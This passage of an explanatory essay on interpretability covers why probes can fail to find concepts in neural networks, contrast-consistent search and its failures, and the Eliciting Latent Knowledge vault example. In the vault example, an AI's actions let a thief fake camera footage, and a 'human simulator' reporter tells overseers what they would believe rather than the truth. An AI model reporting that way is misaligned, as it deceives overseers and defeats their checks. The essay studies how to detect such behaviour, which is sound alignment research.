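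The likely cause is again a lack of contrast. All the oracles were trained on the same questions, none of which were about the secret words. Because a trace of "leaf" was present in every activation, it could not help the "leaf" oracle answer them, so training would have favoured ignoring it. A researcher can look for such blind spots by planting known secrets, and can avoid this one by using an oracle that was not trained on the model being investigated.

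### A rule that no part states

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells of a chess programmer who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program resembled the instruction "get the queen out early". The rule was tacit, meaning that the program followed it without representing it.

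Suppose a chess program gives higher scores to positions in which its pieces can reach more squares. After both sides open by moving the king's pawn forward two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares. If it moves to h5, it can reach 13. Bringing out the king's knight increases the knight's reach only from 3 squares to 5. The program will therefore tend to bring out its queen early, although its scoring formula treats all pieces alike and has no term for the stage of the game.

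This program contains no representation of the rule for a probe to detect. A probe might still learn to predict from the position that the queen will soon move, but it would be predicting the program's behaviour rather than detecting the rule.

The rule can still be investigated. Anyone who reads the formula can work out why the queen comes out early, and can test the explanation by leaving the queen's squares out of the count. If the habit disappears, that is good evidence for the explanation. The same approach can work for a neural network, with the weights in place of the formula.

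Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) support this reply in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they argue that a network's internal mechanisms are implicit explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. A good account must reproduce the network's outputs and match its activations layer by layer. On this view, a rule need not appear as a readable value, because the mechanism that produces the behaviour is itself what researchers are trying to explain.

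The mechanism can be much harder to summarise than a formula for counting squares. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, may choose one move over another because of thousands of positions it has examined. Some part of the program has to record the chosen move, but the reason for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole.

Some rules must be tacit in any system. If a network stored a statement of how knights move, it would also need a mechanism to apply that statement. If that mechanism also relied on a stored statement, it would need another mechanism to apply it, and so on without end unless some mechanism worked without a stored statement.

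A network could pursue a goal through many separate habits without representing the goal itself, and researchers who probed for it would then find nothing. Similarly, many animals behave in ways that tend to leave them with many descendants, although nothing in their brains represents that aim.

### When the truth and a person's belief agree

In other cases the concept varies between inputs and the network may well represent it, but the labels fit a second concept equally well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor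 could forecast this misleading video only if its activations reflected the tampering in some way.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The reporter is a kind of probe, though it may be a large one. People can provide labels only for cases they understand:

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What would a person who saw the video believe? | Can people label it correctly? |
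|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes | No |

One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts what the predictor has computed into human terms, so its answers match the second column. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, so its answers match the third. The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people can label correctly, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

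The argument shows only that training might find the human simulator, not that it would. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough for them to reject a proposal, even if the method would work on most real networks. They also consider richer training data and penalties meant to favour the direct translator, and argue that these fail in the worst case too.

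Von Klinski and colleagues' deception probe avoided a similar confusion, between truth and obedience, because they knew both for every training example. In the vault, truth and human belief differ only in cases that people get wrong. Researchers can create some of these by staging a theft and faking the video, so that they know the diamond is gone but someone who sees only the video does not. Adding these examples to the training data would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who knows as much as the researchers. No staged example can cover tampering that the researchers could not detect.

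### Replacing labels with consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model represents as true without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and a linear probe gives each text a probability of being true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises

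loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could reach a low loss by detecting which word came last.

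Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2 percent accurate. The models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer, were 67.2 percent accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7 percent accurate. In one model, prompts full of wrong answers lowered the model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe was therefore not just detecting the answer the model was about to give. The method sorts answers into two groups but does not identify which group is true, so for each test Burns and colleagues used whichever way of labeling the groups scored higher.

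They argued that few features other than truth would meet the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can meet it. Let h be any such property, for instance whether the question contains an even number of letters, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. Consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

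[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

No probe can do better, not even one that tracks the truth. The theorem shows that functions that do this well exist, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them. What training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, using the same word for both texts in a pair. Probes from contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods now identified the reviews' sentiment only 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Many of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the added word perfectly.

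A probe that detected only the added word would not have lowered the loss, because both texts in a pair contain the same word. The probe has to give one answer for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and the opposite answer for the other two combinations. This is the XOR of the label and the word, so it must already have been linearly readable from the layer's activations.

A more natural test led to the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues added a fictional expert, Alice, whose opinion of each review was randomly positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have represented Alice's opinion as such, because checking whether the word in her opinion matched the final label would have worked equally well.

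In another test, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the final example. The task was to choose the topic of a text. According to the prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism and so always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer. The probes did well on other topics, so they were not bad in general. The other two methods remained accurate on the company texts.

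*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* also compared the method with one that ignores consistency and uses the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. The two methods usually agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, which suggests the consistency condition contributed little.

Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between paired texts, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. A researcher who knew about "Banana" and "Shed" could subtract a separate average for each combination of word and label, which would also remove their XOR. This works only for distractions that someone has noticed. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more elaborate consistency conditions will still fail to separate the model's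 knowledge from the beliefs of people it can imitate, because those beliefs are often consistent too. The human simulator in the vault is an example.

### Concepts that do not match the network's categories

A network may use different categories from the ones researchers probe for. For a network trained on Othello, the difference was only one of labels, and linear probes worked once researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

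Christiano and colleagues describe another mismatch that is easy to resolve. A person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor represents what is at each position (x, y, z). The human category is then a simple function of the predictor's categories, computed by finding the diamond's position and looking up which place contains it.

Whether a linear probe can detect that the diamond is inside the vault depends on how the network stores the diamond's position. If the network has one activation per position, which is 1 when the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, the probe can add up the activations for all positions inside the vault. If three activations hold the diamond's coordinates instead, a linear probe fails. For example, if the vault extends from x = 0 to x = 10, the probe's score at x = 5 is the average of its scores at x = −5 and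 x = 15. A probe that places the diamond inside the vault at 5 must therefore also do so for at least one of −5 and 15, which are both outside. A small two-layer network can succeed because it can check both walls.

The problem is harder when people can't say what the function should be. If a machine took the diamond apart and built an identical stone from the same atoms, people might disagree about whether the original diamond was still in the vault. The predictor could represent the position of every atom, and that still wouldn't settle the question. A better probe would not help, but it may help to ask a more precise question, such as whether the stone has been taken apart.

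The network may also leave out a distinction that people care about. If it represents real and fake diamonds the same way because they look identical on camera, no decoder can tell them apart.

### Searching for a concept by its relations

Using labels commits a researcher to human categories from the start. Kaarel Hänni proposes describing a concept by the relations it must satisfy, then searching the activations for features that satisfy them. The simplest example is contrast-consistent search, which describes truth only by its relation to negation. This approach resembles a method in philosophy that defines a term such as "electron" by the role it plays in a theory.

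More relations can narrow the search. Suppose a feature gives a probability of 0.9 to both the statement P and the statement "if P, then Q". To be consistent, it must give Q at least 0.8, because each statement has a 0.1 probability of being false, so both are true with a probability of at least 0.8. Other concepts have their own relations. In a system that plans by comparing options, the value of the present situation should equal the value of the best option. In a network that simulates physics, energy should stay the same over time within a simulation but differ between simulations.

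Relations can still fit several concepts. If a lottery leads to outcome A with probability q and to outcome B otherwise, its expected utility U satisfies

U(lottery) = q·U(A) + (1 − q)·U(B)

The expected number of umbrellas in each outcome satisfies the same equation. Hänni points out that the expectation of any random variable does, so a search for the model's preferences could return something else. Fine-tuning the model or prompting it in ways that make its preferences more prominent might help. Similarly, the statements that are true in a consistent work of fiction satisfy all the logical relations that truth does.

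Hänni presents the framework as an interim report, and most of the proposed experiments have not yet been run. The framework is attractive mainly because it could apply where nobody can provide labels. It works best for concepts with unusual relations, but truth and preference share their relations with many other concepts.

### Searching for the reason behind a correlation

Another proposal starts with a pattern in the observations and looks inside the network for whatever produces it. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this approach with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change by simple rules at every step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

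Imagine scientists who do not know the rules and see only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A with a frequency of

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 0.0001 percent

In fact this happens on 0.01 percent of steps, 100 times as often. A glider takes exactly 100 steps to travel from A to B. But the scientists have never seen a glider, so they cannot label any examples.

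They train a model to reproduce the sensor readings. In the example, the model fills a grid at random with 10 percent live cells, simulates the rules and outputs what the sensors would record. The scientists then look for an argument, based on the model's own computation, that predicts the extra coincidences. Treating all cells as independent predicts none. A better argument follows a chain of events: the five cells of a glider appear at the start, nothing blocks its path, and it passes A and then B. A glider has four shapes as it moves, and the five cells of any one shape are all alive with a probability of 0.1⁵, so this happens with a probability of about

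4 × 0.1⁵ = 0.00004, or 0.004 percent

This rough figure is still below the observed 0.01 percent, but it is 40 times what coincidence would produce.

The scientists can also use the argument to detect gliders. When B fires 100 steps after A in a new run, they check whether the events in the argument occurred in the model's simulation. If they did, a glider caused the pattern. In the vault, the pattern would be the agreement among all the observations that usually accompany a real diamond. A real diamond normally explains this agreement, so the method should flag cases where tampering explains it instead.

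Rare causes complicate this. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 percent of the correlation and another pattern of cells accounts for the rest. The Alignment Research Center proposes setting a threshold, such as 99.9 percent, and searching for any argument that explains at least that share of the training data but does not cover the new case. If one exists, the new case may not involve a glider. In this example, an argument based only on gliders passes the threshold, so the method flags any case caused by the other pattern.

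The method may also flag real gliders as anomalies. Part of the argument is that gliders form at random at the start, so a glider from an unusual source would look anomalous even if it travelled from A to B normally. One possible remedy is to look for the latest common cause of both sensor readings, which would be the glider in flight rather than its origin. The post leaves open whether this will work. Another difficulty is that anyone can add an irrelevant condition to an argument, such as a distant cell being dead. The argument would then not cover new cases in which that cell is alive, and with enough such conditions every new case would look anomalous. The Alignment Research Center hoped to exclude these arguments by their structure.

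The search is easy in the example because the model simulates the grid explicitly and the argument is short. Neither is true of a trained network with billions of parameters, and the post leaves open how to check whether a general argument covers a particular case. The post does show how a concept could be located by its role in producing observations, without a name or label.

### The case for optimism

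A network's activations can encode a concept in a form that no efficient probe can read, even when the concept is well defined and the labels are correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless defend what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise.

A network can do well on new inputs only by using regularities in its training data. Regularities allow a shorter description, so such a network should contain some structure to explain, unlike one that has memorised random labels. But a short description is not necessarily understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file does not generally make it easier to understand.

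They argue that this kind of research would be intractable if the principle were false. That is a reason to hope the principle is true and to test it, but not evidence for it. They also accept that what counts as a good explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what people want to do with the explanation. Learning new concepts from networks could therefore make more of the networks' mechanisms understandable.

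If the principle is true, it is most promising for constant and tacit rules, because researchers could find these by studying weights and mechanisms even where probes have nothing to detect. It is less promising for the vault, because a researcher who fully understood both the direct translator and the human simulator could tell which one training had produced, but would still need a way to train the right one.
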